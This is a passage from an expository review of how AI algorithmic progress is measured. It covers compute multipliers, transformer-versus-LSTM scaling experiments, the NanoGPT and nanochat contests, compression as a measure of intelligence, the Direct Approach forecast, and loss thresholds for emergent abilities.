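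Whitfill argues that the correlation between dataset size and algorithm quality could have either sign. It could be positive because firms with the largest datasets may also have the most skilled engineers, or negative because a firm with better algorithms may be able to release the best model without collecting as much data. His one piece of evidence supports a negative correlation. Experiments that hold the method fixed put $\beta$ at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. As a first pass, he concludes that Ho and colleagues may have overstated the rate of progress by a factor of nine, in which case effective data would grow by about 10% a year instead of by a factor of about 2.5.

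This evidence is weak, as Whitfill acknowledges, because the exponents could differ for many other reasons. The experimental value describes the loss above a floor, while Ho and colleagues' main law has no floor. But their exponents changed little when they added one, and they suspect the range of their data explains the difference from the experimental value. About 80% of their models with known compute used between $4 \times 10^{17}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP, and over that range the two scaling laws have similar slopes. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's note as finding that progress may be ten times smaller, but Whitfill does not establish whether the threefold figure is too high or too low.

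### Measuring the gains by experiment

Experiments avoid this bias because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. Gundlach and colleagues started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced its newer components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats per token. Most gains were small. A newer way of encoding each token's position in the text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function (the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input) by a factor of 1.17, and changes to the learning-rate schedule by a factor of less than 1.05. Rescaling the network's internal signals earlier in each layer had a larger effect, a factor of 1.87, while simplifying the rescaling step reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.09.

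Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" transformer with four of the older components at once. Multiplying the separately measured gains implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. An old component may perform worse among new ones than it did in the design it came from. Multiplying gains reported in separate papers will therefore tend to overestimate total progress.

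They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a series of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and about 20 million for the LSTMs. All the models learned from C4, a collection of web text. The main scaling runs used roughly $10^{16}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. With the floor set at 1.9 nats, the fitted curves were

$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067}, \qquad L_{\text{transformer}} = 1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$$

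The retro transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093. The changes made to transformers since 2017 therefore gave about the same multiplier at every scale tested, while the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with scale. At a loss of 5.3 the modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and at a loss of 4.4 it needed 29 times less. (The first version of the paper gave 6.3 and 26.)

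The multiplier grows as the two fitted curves are extended, and its size depends on the direction of matching. The values below are approximate because they come from rounded coefficients.

| Compute (FLOP) | Transformer over LSTM, matching upwards | Transformer over LSTM, matching downwards |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 15 | 7 |
| $10^{17}$ | 37 | 14 |
| $10^{19}$ | 220 | 49 |
| $10^{22}$ | 3,200 | 340 |

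Only the first two rows are close to the range of the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues define their multiplier by matching downwards, which gives the smaller number here. Effective compute requires matching upwards, which at $10^{22}$ FLOP gives a multiplier almost ten times as large from the same pair of curves.

Ho and colleagues had also estimated the effect of the transformer by adding a term for it to their law. They found that transformers lowered the loss by 4.6%, as much as using 7.2 times the compute would, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7 times. Gundlach and colleagues credit them with an estimate of 60 times. The 60 probably comes from Hernandez and Brown's 61-fold saving in machine translation, which Ho and colleagues mention as an example.

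### Extrapolating over five orders of magnitude

To compare their results with the historical trend, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute of leading models in 2023, which they estimated at around $10^{22}$ FLOP. They added a factor of two from other papers for mixture-of-experts designs. They also calculated the gain from dividing compute between model size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, rather than as Kaplan and colleagues had earlier advised. They estimated the total gain over the LSTM at 3,360-fold in the revised version of their paper, down from 6,930-fold in the first.

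The gains are far smaller at a fixed, small amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for less than a tenfold gain in their own experiments, and they estimated from other papers that the innovations they had not tested added less than another tenfold. A researcher who kept using small amounts of compute would therefore have gained less than 100-fold over the whole period. Most of the 3,360-fold gain appears only when compute also grows by a factor of about 4.2 a year, as it did at the frontier. A law like Ho and colleagues', which links progress to the calendar, may therefore attribute gains from larger training runs to the passage of time.

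The total for the frontier is much less certain than the difference in exponents at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues recalculated the total with the gap between the two exponents 25% larger and 25% smaller than they measured. When they kept the curve fixed at $10^{16}$ FLOP, where they had data, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, a factor of 74. When they changed the exponent without fixing the curve at any measured point, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16-million-fold. The first test is fairer because the second also changes the predicted losses in the range where they had measurements.

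The statistical error on each exponent is at most 0.001. The larger risk is that the curves change shape beyond the range of the experiments, or that the LSTMs could have been better. Gundlach and colleagues took most of the LSTM settings from a 2017 study of models with 10 million parameters, and they acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or change how it grows. On the other hand, the models processed text in sequences of only 128 tokens, or about 100 words, which may have favoured the LSTMs because transformers tend to gain more from longer sequences. Nobody has trained a well-tuned LSTM with $10^{22}$ FLOP to see which effect is larger.

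The total is also further from Ho and colleagues' result than it seems. Gundlach and colleagues compare it with the 22,000-fold gain and describe both as covering 2012 to 2023. But Ho and colleagues started counting in 2014, the year of the earliest model whose training compute they knew. Gundlach and colleagues attribute to them a rate of 2.83 times a year, which would give a gain of about 93,000-fold over eleven years. The two estimates would then differ by a factor of 28 instead of 6.5. Both are uncertain enough that it would mean little whether they agreed.

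Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless describe the experiments as conclusive evidence that progress has favoured large scales. The experiments clearly show that the transformer's advantage over this LSTM grew within the range tested, but how much of frontier progress this explains depends on the extrapolation beyond that range. Benchmark-based estimates can't yet settle the question, because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lacked the data to analyse scale dependence.

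### Small GPT-2 models on OpenWebText

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports experiments with somewhat larger models, small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run trained a model for 50,000 steps on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The multiplier compared how many steps the baseline and the changed model needed to reach the same validation loss.

| Change to the model | Multiplier, 50 million parameters | Multiplier, 110 million parameters |
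|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside the network, and rotary encoding marks each token's position. The last two changes reduce the work or memory needed to relate tokens to one another. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* classifies the first two as compute-independent because they helped at both sizes, and the last two as compute-dependent because they did harm only at the smaller size.

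The measurements fit this division poorly. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Their multipliers therefore also depend on scale, as defined here, but they shrink as the model grows. If the decline continued, the changes would help a large model little. Two model sizes are too few to tell whether it would, and the runs were short compared with the about 600,000 steps it takes to train the full-size model to convergence.

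Two of the multipliers for the larger model are also inconsistent with the losses reported beside them. The model with sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, below the baseline's 3.542, so it must have matched the baseline before its run ended. By the researchers' formula, its multiplier should then be at least 1, but they report 0.96. The multiplier for multi-query attention has the same problem, though the difference in loss is much smaller (3.535 against 3.542).

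FlashAttention, by contrast, barely changed the multiplier, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes. It performs the same calculation while moving less data between parts of the processor's memory. Because the multiplier counts operations, it leaves this gain out, though a developer paying for processor time would value it.

### Two public contests

The NanoGPT speedrun measures training time instead of operations. According to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the task is to train a model with 124 million active parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as fast as possible on a machine with eight H100 processors. The starting point was AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which took 45 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record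 had fallen to 3 minutes by January 2025 and later fell to 2 minutes and 20 seconds. An entry described in *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) took 81.2 seconds.

This is a 33-fold reduction in time on the same type of machine, but it is not a compute multiplier of 33. Some improvements reduce the number of training steps, but others use less precise arithmetic or speed up communication between processors, which saves time without reducing the number of operations. Because all the entries train models of the same small size to the same loss, the contest also provides little evidence about whether the improvements would hold in larger models.

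The leaderboard for nanochat, a newer project of Karpathy's, uses a different target. Entrants try to beat the largest GPT-2 model, released in 2019, on CORE, a score that combines results from many downstream tasks. A copy of the documentation hosted by Mintlify lists GPT-2's score as 0.2565 and its training time as 168 hours. The leaderboard also lists each new model's validation loss in bits per byte, but the loss doesn't count toward the target.

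| Run, 2026 | Training time (hours) | Validation loss (bits per byte) | CORE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | 0.74833 | 0.2585 |
| 2 February | 2.91 | 0.74504 | 0.2578 |
| 5 February | 2.76 | 0.74645 | 0.2602 |

The run with the lowest loss has the lowest CORE score of the three. The losses differ by less than half a percent and the scores by less than one percent, so this could easily be chance. But the choice of target can still affect the result of a contest. Only the run of 2 February would have met a target loss of 0.746, while only the run of 5 February would have met a target CORE score of 0.26.

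### What nobody checked

None of this work tested whether models with the same loss had the same abilities. Ho and colleagues used only perplexity. The experiments on OpenWebText compared validation losses and did not test the models on any downstream task. The speedrun measures the time taken to reach a target loss, regardless of what else the model can do. The nanochat leaderboard does measure abilities, but its runs differ in both loss and method and were not designed to compare models at equal loss.

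Gundlach and colleagues mention exam questions such as those in MMLU as one way to study the effect of tokenizers, but left this outside the scope of their work. Such exams would have been of little use at the scale of their experiments, because models with losses this high would probably score at chance on most of them, whichever architecture they used. A loss of 5.3 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 200, and a loss of 4.4 to about 81.

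## Arguments for and against treating prediction loss as a measure of intelligence

The use of loss in effective-compute estimates rests on the old idea that predicting text well takes intelligence. Text records the results of many other activities, so a good predictor has to model those activities to some extent. After "347 × 28 =", a program that has learned only which digits are common will spread its probability over many numbers, while one that can multiply will put nearly all of it on 9,716. Predicting the next move in the record of a chess game likewise takes some judgement of the position. Each such regularity a model learns lowers its loss, so a low loss on varied text is evidence that the model has learned many of them.

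Prediction loss is weaker evidence of any particular ability than of overall capability. A model can also lower its loss by memorising song lyrics or learning how news agencies format dates, because training rewards whatever reduces loss the most, however little intelligence it takes.

### Prediction as compression

The formal version of the argument is based on compression. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces it from Claude Shannon's 1948 work on coding, through Matthew Mahoney's 1999 proposal to use text compression as a test for AI, to the 2006 Hutter Prize for compressing Wikipedia.

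The link between prediction and compression is exact. Suppose a sender and a receiver have copies of the same language model, and the sender wants to transmit a text in as few bits as possible. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. If the model gives the actual token a probability of 80%, its share might run from 0 to 0.8. The sender then divides that share among the possible second tokens in the same way. If the actual second token has a probability of 50%, its share is half as wide and might run from 0.4 to 0.8.

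After the last token, the width of the interval is the product of all the probabilities, or 0.4 in this case. The sender transmits a binary number that picks out the interval. The receiver runs the same model and recovers each token by checking whose share the number falls in. Picking out an interval of width $w$ takes at most $-\log_2 w + 2$ bits, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so

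$$\text{bits} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}) + 2$$

The sum is the model's total loss on the text, in bits. A model with a loss of 2 nats per token therefore compresses a text of 1,000 tokens to at most 2,888 bits. Language models are very good compressors by this measure. *Know Your Limits* (2025) gives 0.85 bits per byte of Wikipedia text for transformer-based methods and 2.58 for gzip, a common file-compression program. A gigabyte of Wikipedia would shrink to about 106 megabytes with the transformer-based methods and 323 with gzip.

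One can also try to turn a compressor into a predictor by giving each text the probability $2^{-n}$, where $n$ is the length of its compressed form in bits. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) prove in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that an efficient version of this works for compressors that preserve alphabetical order, as the interval method does. For other compressors it can fail if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most cryptographers believe they do. For example, a text might consist of a long string of digits generated from a short key, followed by the key itself. A compressor can read the whole text and keep only the key, but a predictor working from left to right sees digits that look random until it reaches the key. So although low loss guarantees good compression, the converse doesn't hold.

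In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of intelligence that connects it to compression. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) summarises their definition as the capacity to achieve goals across a wide array of scenarios. The formal version gives each environment a weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it, so environments with shorter descriptions count for more. An agent that finds short descriptions of what it observes, as a good compressor does, has an advantage in the environments that count most. But the definition scores agents on the goals they achieve, which also requires choosing good actions.

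Loss also leaves out the size of the model. A receiver needs the model to decode the text, so the full code should include the model's parameters. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the parameters add a negligible amount if one compresses enough text. But the largest text collection in their experiments has 131 million characters, while a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, over 100 times as much. Legg and Hutter's weights depend on the length of the whole program, whereas loss measures only how many bits it takes to describe a text to someone who already has the model. Loss therefore doesn't distinguish a compact theory of the text from a vast store of memorised facts that predicts it equally well.

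A common objection is that a .zip program compresses text without understanding it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, replies that even this program is sensitive to some structure in the text, but grants that compression alone does not determine what a compressor has understood. The reply only partly supports using loss as a measure of intelligence, because two models with the same loss can have learned different regularities that save the same number of bits.

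### Compression and benchmark scores

Huang and colleagues tested whether models that compress text better also score higher on benchmarks. They used 31 public models from different organisations, with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters and no post-training. To reduce the chance that the models had already trained on the test text, they collected text from June to October 2023. They gave every model 1,900 tokens of context and measured bits per character, which for plain English is the same as bits per byte.

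| Area | Text compressed | Benchmarks | Correlation with average score | Typical error of a linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | 5 | −0.935 | 1.9 points |
| Coding | Python code from GitHub | 3 | −0.937 | 4.0 points |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers | 4 | −0.953 | 3.1 points |

A correlation of −1 would mean that all the models lie exactly on a falling straight line. Averaged over the three areas, the correlation was −0.93 and the typical error was 3.1 points. The mathematics result excludes three models from Alibaba's Qwen series. A test for memorised text suggested that these models had seen problems from two of the benchmarks during pretraining, and they generally scored above the line.

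Huang and colleagues call the relation a universal principle, which is more than 31 models of similar age can establish. Their own results also include pairs of models that compress the same text almost equally well, and some of these pairs have quite different scores:

| Area | Models | Bits per character | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Llama-1-65b and Qwen-72b | 0.557 and 0.557 | 61.0 and 61.7 |
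| Mathematics | Llama-2-7b and DeepSeek-LLM-7b | 0.500 and 0.500 | 21.3 and 22.8 |
| Coding | StarCoderBase and Qwen-72b | 0.255 and 0.256 | 33.8 and 44.7 |
| Coding | CodeLlama-34b and DeepSeek-Coder-33b | 0.226 and 0.225 | 46.5 and 52.0 |

The scores are nearly the same in knowledge and mathematics, but StarCoderBase and Qwen-72b differ by 10.9 points in coding, about as much as Meta's Llama-1 models improved on the same tests between 13 and 65 billion parameters. Part of this gap may come from the benchmarks, for instance if one model was trained on more exercises of the same type. Huang and colleagues suspect something similar of the DeepSeek-Coder models, which all scored well above the line, but they had no reliable way to check.

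Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the coding test with newer models that specialise in code. They found no clear correlation between compression and scores on the original three Python benchmarks. Some models did badly because they answered in the wrong format or wrote placeholders instead of code. Others may have done too well because their pretraining data included instructions with answers. Xuyang and colleagues therefore trained every model briefly on the same 4,995 correctly formatted answers, which reduced a small StarCoder2 model's empty answers on one benchmark from 136 to 1. They also added other programming languages and tasks such as explaining and repairing code.

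With these changes, bits per character again correlated strongly with performance, but with the logarithm of the average score (a correlation of −0.956), so equal drops in bits per character multiply the score by the same factor instead of adding the same number of points. A compute multiplier is affected by the scatter around this curve but not by its shape. The scatter was larger on single tasks and on SQL, a database language. Xuyang and colleagues concede that the fit isn't accurate enough to calculate a model's coding ability from its compression.

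### The Direct Approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, a forecasting method that interprets loss without benchmarks. It converts a model's reducible loss into the length of text over which the model can pass for the human source it imitates. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett calls the framework very speculative.

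Imagine an ideal judge who knows the exact probabilities that the human source and the model give to every token. The judge reads a text of unknown origin and updates the odds that a human wrote it after each token, multiplying them by the human probability of that token divided by the model's. If a human did write the text, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by the reducible loss, $L - E$, at every token. A judge who starts with even odds and wants to reach a confidence of $q$ therefore needs about this many tokens:

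$$k \approx s \cdot \frac{\ln\frac{q}{1-q}}{L - E}$$

For the ideal judge, $s$ is 1. Real people miss most of the clues and need more text, so for them $s$ is greater than 1. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* calls $s$ the slowdown factor and uses a median of 53.1.

The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues gives Chinchilla a reducible loss of roughly 0.25 nats per token. At that loss, the ideal judge needs $\ln 9 / 0.25$, or about 9 tokens, to be 90% confident. A human expert needs about 470, perhaps a page of text. Epoch AI estimates that a typical scientific paper has 5,600 tokens. To pass for a scientist over that length, a model would need a reducible loss of 0.021 nats per token, a twelfth of Chinchilla's. In the same scaling law, reducible loss falls roughly as $C^{-0.15}$ when developers divide compute $C$ well between model size and data, so the model would need about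 ten million times Chinchilla's compute, or around $6 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP with the methods of the time.

This calculation treats loss as more than an ordinal scale. Because halving the reducible loss doubles the length of text, the floor must be a true zero and ratios above it must be meaningful. Replacing loss with perplexity would leave a compute multiplier unchanged but make this formula wrong. The estimate of the floor must also be accurate. If the floor were 1.82 nats instead of 1.69, the model in the example would have a reducible loss of only 0.12, and the expert would need twice as much text.

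A reader of *A proposed method for forecasting AI* on the forum LessWrong objected that the fitted floor $E$ may be only the lowest loss that one architecture can reach with one kind of training and data, rather than the entropy of text. If so, $L - E$ underestimates the distance between the model and its source, and the two are easier to tell apart than the formula implies.

The slowdown factor is even less certain. Epoch AI took it from an internal poll, because nobody had reliable data on how quickly trained judges can detect a model's writing. The poll's 15th and 85th percentiles were 9.84 and 290, so the expert in the example might need between 90 and 2,500 tokens. Epoch AI also had to model scientific writing with a law fitted to internet text.

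A model can be capable without passing for a human expert. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) gives the example of programming. If nobody can tell a model's code repository from an expert's, the model can program, but a model could program well without passing that test. Epoch AI therefore treats its result as a soft upper bound on the compute required. The standard also rewards reproducing human mistakes. If 30% of writers named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the best predictor would give "Sydney" a probability of 30%. A model that always put its probability on Canberra would have a higher loss and would be easier to tell apart from the human writers.

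Epoch AI forecast a date by comparing this requirement with projected effective compute. It derived the requirement from prediction loss on text, but it took the rate of algorithmic progress from image classification and adjusted it using another internal poll. The forecast therefore assumes that a compute multiplier measured by accuracy at classifying images, once adjusted, also holds for predicting text.

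### People against small language models

One argument against treating low loss as a sign of high intelligence in general is that people predict text worse than weak language models do. In the first experiment in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people read passages from OpenWebText one token at a time and guessed the most likely next token. They got 29% of their 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text, and even a model with 125 million parameters did better than every participant. Practice hardly helped, since the seven people who made over 500 guesses each scored between 26% and 32%.

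Part of the gap arose because the models' tokenizer splits text in ways unfamiliar to people. The gap became much smaller when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words. They caution that the tokenizer may not account for all of this reduction, since the filter also tends to remove rare names, which models predict better than people do.

Their second experiment measured perplexity instead of accuracy. Nobody can quickly give probabilities for 50,000 tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore showed 54 people a passage with two candidates for the next token, the real one and one generated by a small GPT-2 model, and asked how likely each was. If $h(x)$ is a person's probability for token $x$ and $y$ is the real next token, then

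$$h(y) = \left(\sum_x \frac{h(x)}{h(y)}\right)^{-1}$$

because the probabilities of all the tokens add up to 1. One can thus estimate $h(y)$ by comparing the real token with a sample of alternatives. By this estimate people had a higher perplexity than the small GPT-2, which has only 117 million parameters. This result is less convincing than the first. Participants could choose only 11 values between 1% and 99%, and some found the scoring hard to understand, so their answers may partly reflect difficulty with stating probabilities.

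Predicting text requires weighing every plausible continuation, including names and facts that few people know, whereas writing requires only one good continuation. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) therefore suggests that the models may have predicted better than people because they stored more general knowledge, and adds that a good next-token predictor may still plan poorly. Shlegeris and colleagues themselves point out that people write more coherent text than GPT-2.

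Loss therefore can't rank people and language models on one scale of intelligence. It may be more like reaction time, which correlates with intelligence in people but is a poor substitute for it. The Direct Approach partly avoids this problem because it compares the model with the source of the text, not with a human predictor. A model can predict text far better than any person and still produce text that can be distinguished from human writing within a page.

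### What an average hides

Loss gives every token the same weight, but a skill may depend on very few of them. Suppose that one token in 10,000 completes a difficult step of reasoning. Model A gives the right token a probability of 5% in such places, for an error of 3.00 nats, and model B gives it 95%, for an error of 0.05. Everywhere else the models are identical. B can do the reasoning and A mostly can't, but their average losses differ by only

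$$\frac{3.00 - 0.05}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0003 \text{ nats}$$

On the invented loss curve used earlier, this difference corresponds to a multiplier of 1.007 at $10^{22}$ FLOP. If the reasoning step made up one token in 1,000, the multiplier would be 1.08, and at one in 100 it would be 2.1. The change in skill is the same in all three cases, but the multiplier depends on how often the skill appears in the validation text.

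A difference of 0.0003 nats would also be hard to measure. Huang and colleagues drew three different samples of 131 million characters from the same web text, and a model's result typically varied by 0.002 bits per character from sample to sample. At about four characters per token, that is roughly 20 times the difference between A and B. Testing both models on the same sample would cancel much of this noise, but few published losses can be compared this way.

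Defenders of loss can reply that the example is artificial. Models rarely improve on only one token in 10,000, because the training that teaches a hard skill usually teaches many easier ones too. This is probably why loss correlates with benchmark scores as strongly as it does. But this pattern depends on how developers have trained models so far, and a developer can break it by adding data for one specific skill.

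Which model has the lower loss can also depend on the text. Two models that Huang and colleagues tested, Llama-2-70b and Mixtral-8x7b, change places:

| Text and matching benchmarks | Llama-2-70b, bits per character | Mixtral-8x7b, bits per character | Llama-2-70b, score | Mixtral-8x7b, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, knowledge | 0.527 | 0.559 | 63.1 | 63.2 |
| Python code, coding | 0.287 | 0.274 | 30.4 | 39.1 |
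| Mathematics papers, mathematics | 0.429 | 0.394 | 40.4 | 48.9 |

On a mixture of web pages and mathematics papers, Llama-2-70b would have a lower loss than Mixtral if web pages made up more than about 52% of the characters, and a higher loss otherwise. The mixture chosen would therefore determine whether a multiplier for the methods behind these models was above or below 1. If the text were mostly web pages, Llama-2-70b would count as more capable, although Mixtral scored at least as well in all three areas.

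One answer is to measure loss on text that resembles the task. Huang and colleagues did this, and found that the correlations between loss and benchmark scores were much weaker when they paired mathematics benchmarks with web pages, or knowledge benchmarks with code. For MMLU, changing the text from web pages to textbooks strengthened the correlation from −0.89 to −0.93. For mathematics problems that the models solved by writing short programs, a mixture of code and mathematics papers worked better than either alone. But anyone who selects text because loss on it correlates with a benchmark is relying on the benchmark to decide which abilities matter.

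### Ranking similar models

A more modest defence is that loss need only rank models that are alike in most other ways, and was never meant to compare people with models, or even arbitrary pairs of models. Huang and colleagues' results strongly support this. In every model family they tested at more than one size, models with fewer bits per character also had higher average scores in all three areas.

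This result is less impressive than it looks, because larger models within a family both predict better and score higher, so the number of parameters would have ranked them just as well. Loss adds information beyond size only if it also ranks models correctly across families, and the pairs with equal compression but unequal scores show that it sometimes doesn't. *Compression Hacking* (2025) reports a similar contrast for another compression metric, which appears to describe a model's internal representations rather than its predictions. That metric's rank correlation with capability was between 0.83 and 1.00 within families but only 0.45 across architectures. This is indirect evidence about loss, but it shows that a metric can rank models very well within families and still compare different designs poorly.

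If nothing changes but scale, loss is probably a good guide to which of two runs is more capable, so a developer can use it to check whether a larger run of the same method is going to plan. It is much less useful for estimating compute multipliers, because a multiplier compares two different methods. If the methods differ only by a small change to the learning-rate schedule, the models will be similar, and a multiplier measured by loss may hold for most abilities. Replacing the architecture or the training data makes the models less similar, and effective compute is supposed to measure these changes too. When the comparison spans a decade of progress, the old and new methods differ in nearly every respect.

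Researchers who use loss to compare only similar models therefore give up the claims that low loss is intelligence and that equal loss must mean equal ability. They can still claim that equal loss means equal ability for a particular pair of methods, but they have to test this by matching models on loss and comparing what the models can do.

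## From loss to task scores: smooth gains, thresholds and emergent abilities

If the training method stays fixed and only the scale changes, models with equal loss get nearly equal task scores. The best evidence comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models with the same architecture, tokenizer and text corpus, which was four parts English to one part Chinese. Three of the models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. Du and colleagues tested checkpoints (saved copies) of these three about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens each.

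All the models took 12 tests, six in English and six similar ones in Chinese. The tests covered factual questions, choosing the most likely continuation of a scene, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exam questions and mathematical word problems. When Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. For example, at a loss of about 2.0, scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, did not distinguish one model from another.

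The models' scores followed separate curves on most tasks when plotted against training compute instead of loss, as one would expect if loss matters more than compute. A small model trained on a huge amount of text uses more compute than a model with a better balance of size and data would need to reach the same loss, so judging it by compute overestimates its ability.

| Test | Rank correlation with loss | Linear correlation with loss |
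|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −0.996 | −0.994 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a scene) | −0.996 | −0.994 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | −0.977 | −0.963 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | −0.975 | −0.874 |
| C-Eval (exams in Chinese) | −0.831 | −0.884 |
| MMLU (exams in English) | −0.804 | −0.903 |

A rank correlation of −1 would mean that a checkpoint with lower loss always scores higher. These correlations are strong, but they cover whole training runs, in which loss and scores both change a great deal, so they would still be close to −1 even if models with equal loss had scores a few points apart.

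Du and colleagues found the same pattern in two families of models from other developers, Pythia and LLaMA, with one exception. Early in training, while its loss was above 1.8, the largest LLaMA model scored worse than smaller ones with the same loss. Du and colleagues took these values from published graphs, and they suspect that smoothing of the curves caused the discrepancy.

The experiment supports the claim that loss is enough to predict task scores when model size and the amount of data vary. Du and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test very different architectures or training algorithms, which are among the changes that compute multipliers are supposed to measure.

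### The threshold at a loss of 2.2

On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Chance on MMLU is 25%, because each question has four options. The 28 smaller models remained close to chance on all four tests. The value of 2.2 applies only to this corpus and tokenizer.

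Researchers were already arguing about such jumps. Wei and colleagues had introduced the term "emergent abilities" in 2022 for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. One objection was that size could not be the deciding factor. LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because it had trained on more and better-filtered text.

Du and colleagues responded by defining emergence in terms of loss. On their definition, an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If $\eta$ is the threshold, the score above chance is

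$$S(L) = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ rises as loss falls. With a fixed amount of training data, larger models have lower loss, so a threshold in loss also looks like a threshold in size. But a smaller model can cross it too if it trains on enough text.

### Whether the scoring creates the threshold

The other objection came from Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that the jumps were produced by the way researchers score answers. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, summarise one of their examples. Suppose that an answer is $\ell$ tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. If the model has a loss of $L$ nats per token on such answers, it gives each right token a probability of about $e^{-L}$, so

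$$\text{accuracy} \approx e^{-\ell L}$$

For answers of ten tokens, this gives:

| Loss per answer token (nats) | Probability of each right token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.36 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 0.22 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 0.11 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 59.9% |

The model improves steadily, but on a test of 100 questions it would probably score zero at first and then seem to acquire the ability suddenly. More attempts per question would reveal the ability sooner. With 100 independent attempts at each question, the model in the first row would answer about 9% of the questions correctly at least once.

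Du and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability a model gives to the right option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. The probability of the right option stayed flat until the same threshold and then rose. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, which is the score for giving all four options equal probability.

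A model can improve in that way without knowing any of the answers. A model that always puts 100% on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, and it can halve this by spreading its probability evenly, without reading the questions. Du and colleagues think the same thing happened in graphs that Schaeffer and colleagues had published for four tasks. As Du and colleagues read them, only the largest model did better than chance. This part of their reply is less certain because they had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the Brier score.

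Their evidence also has a gap, because they reported continuous measures for the two exam benchmarks but scored GSM8K only by exact match. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation is most plausible for GSM8K, since a word problem takes several steps and one mistake usually makes the answer wrong. The threshold on GSM8K may therefore be at least partly an effect of scoring.

A small experiment gives some independent support for real thresholds. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 2.4 million parameters to predict several interleaved sequences of numbers. A label marked which sequence was about to resume. The model first learned to continue a resumed sequence after seeing one of its values. It didn't learn to use the label to predict that first value until well into training. They measured squared error,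 which is continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the delay. But the task is artificial, so the result is only weak evidence of how common such delays are in the abilities people care about.

### How wrong answers affect the score

Multiple-choice accuracy depends on more than the loss on the right answer, because the model also has to prefer that answer to the wrong ones. Take a question with two options, and suppose that four successive checkpoints give these probabilities to the text of each answer:

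| Checkpoint | Right answer | Wrong answer | Loss on right answer (nats) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 3.91 | wrong |
| 2 | 4% | 5% | 3.22 | wrong |
| 3 | 5% | 4% | 3.00 | right |
| 4 | 6% | 7% | 2.81 | wrong |

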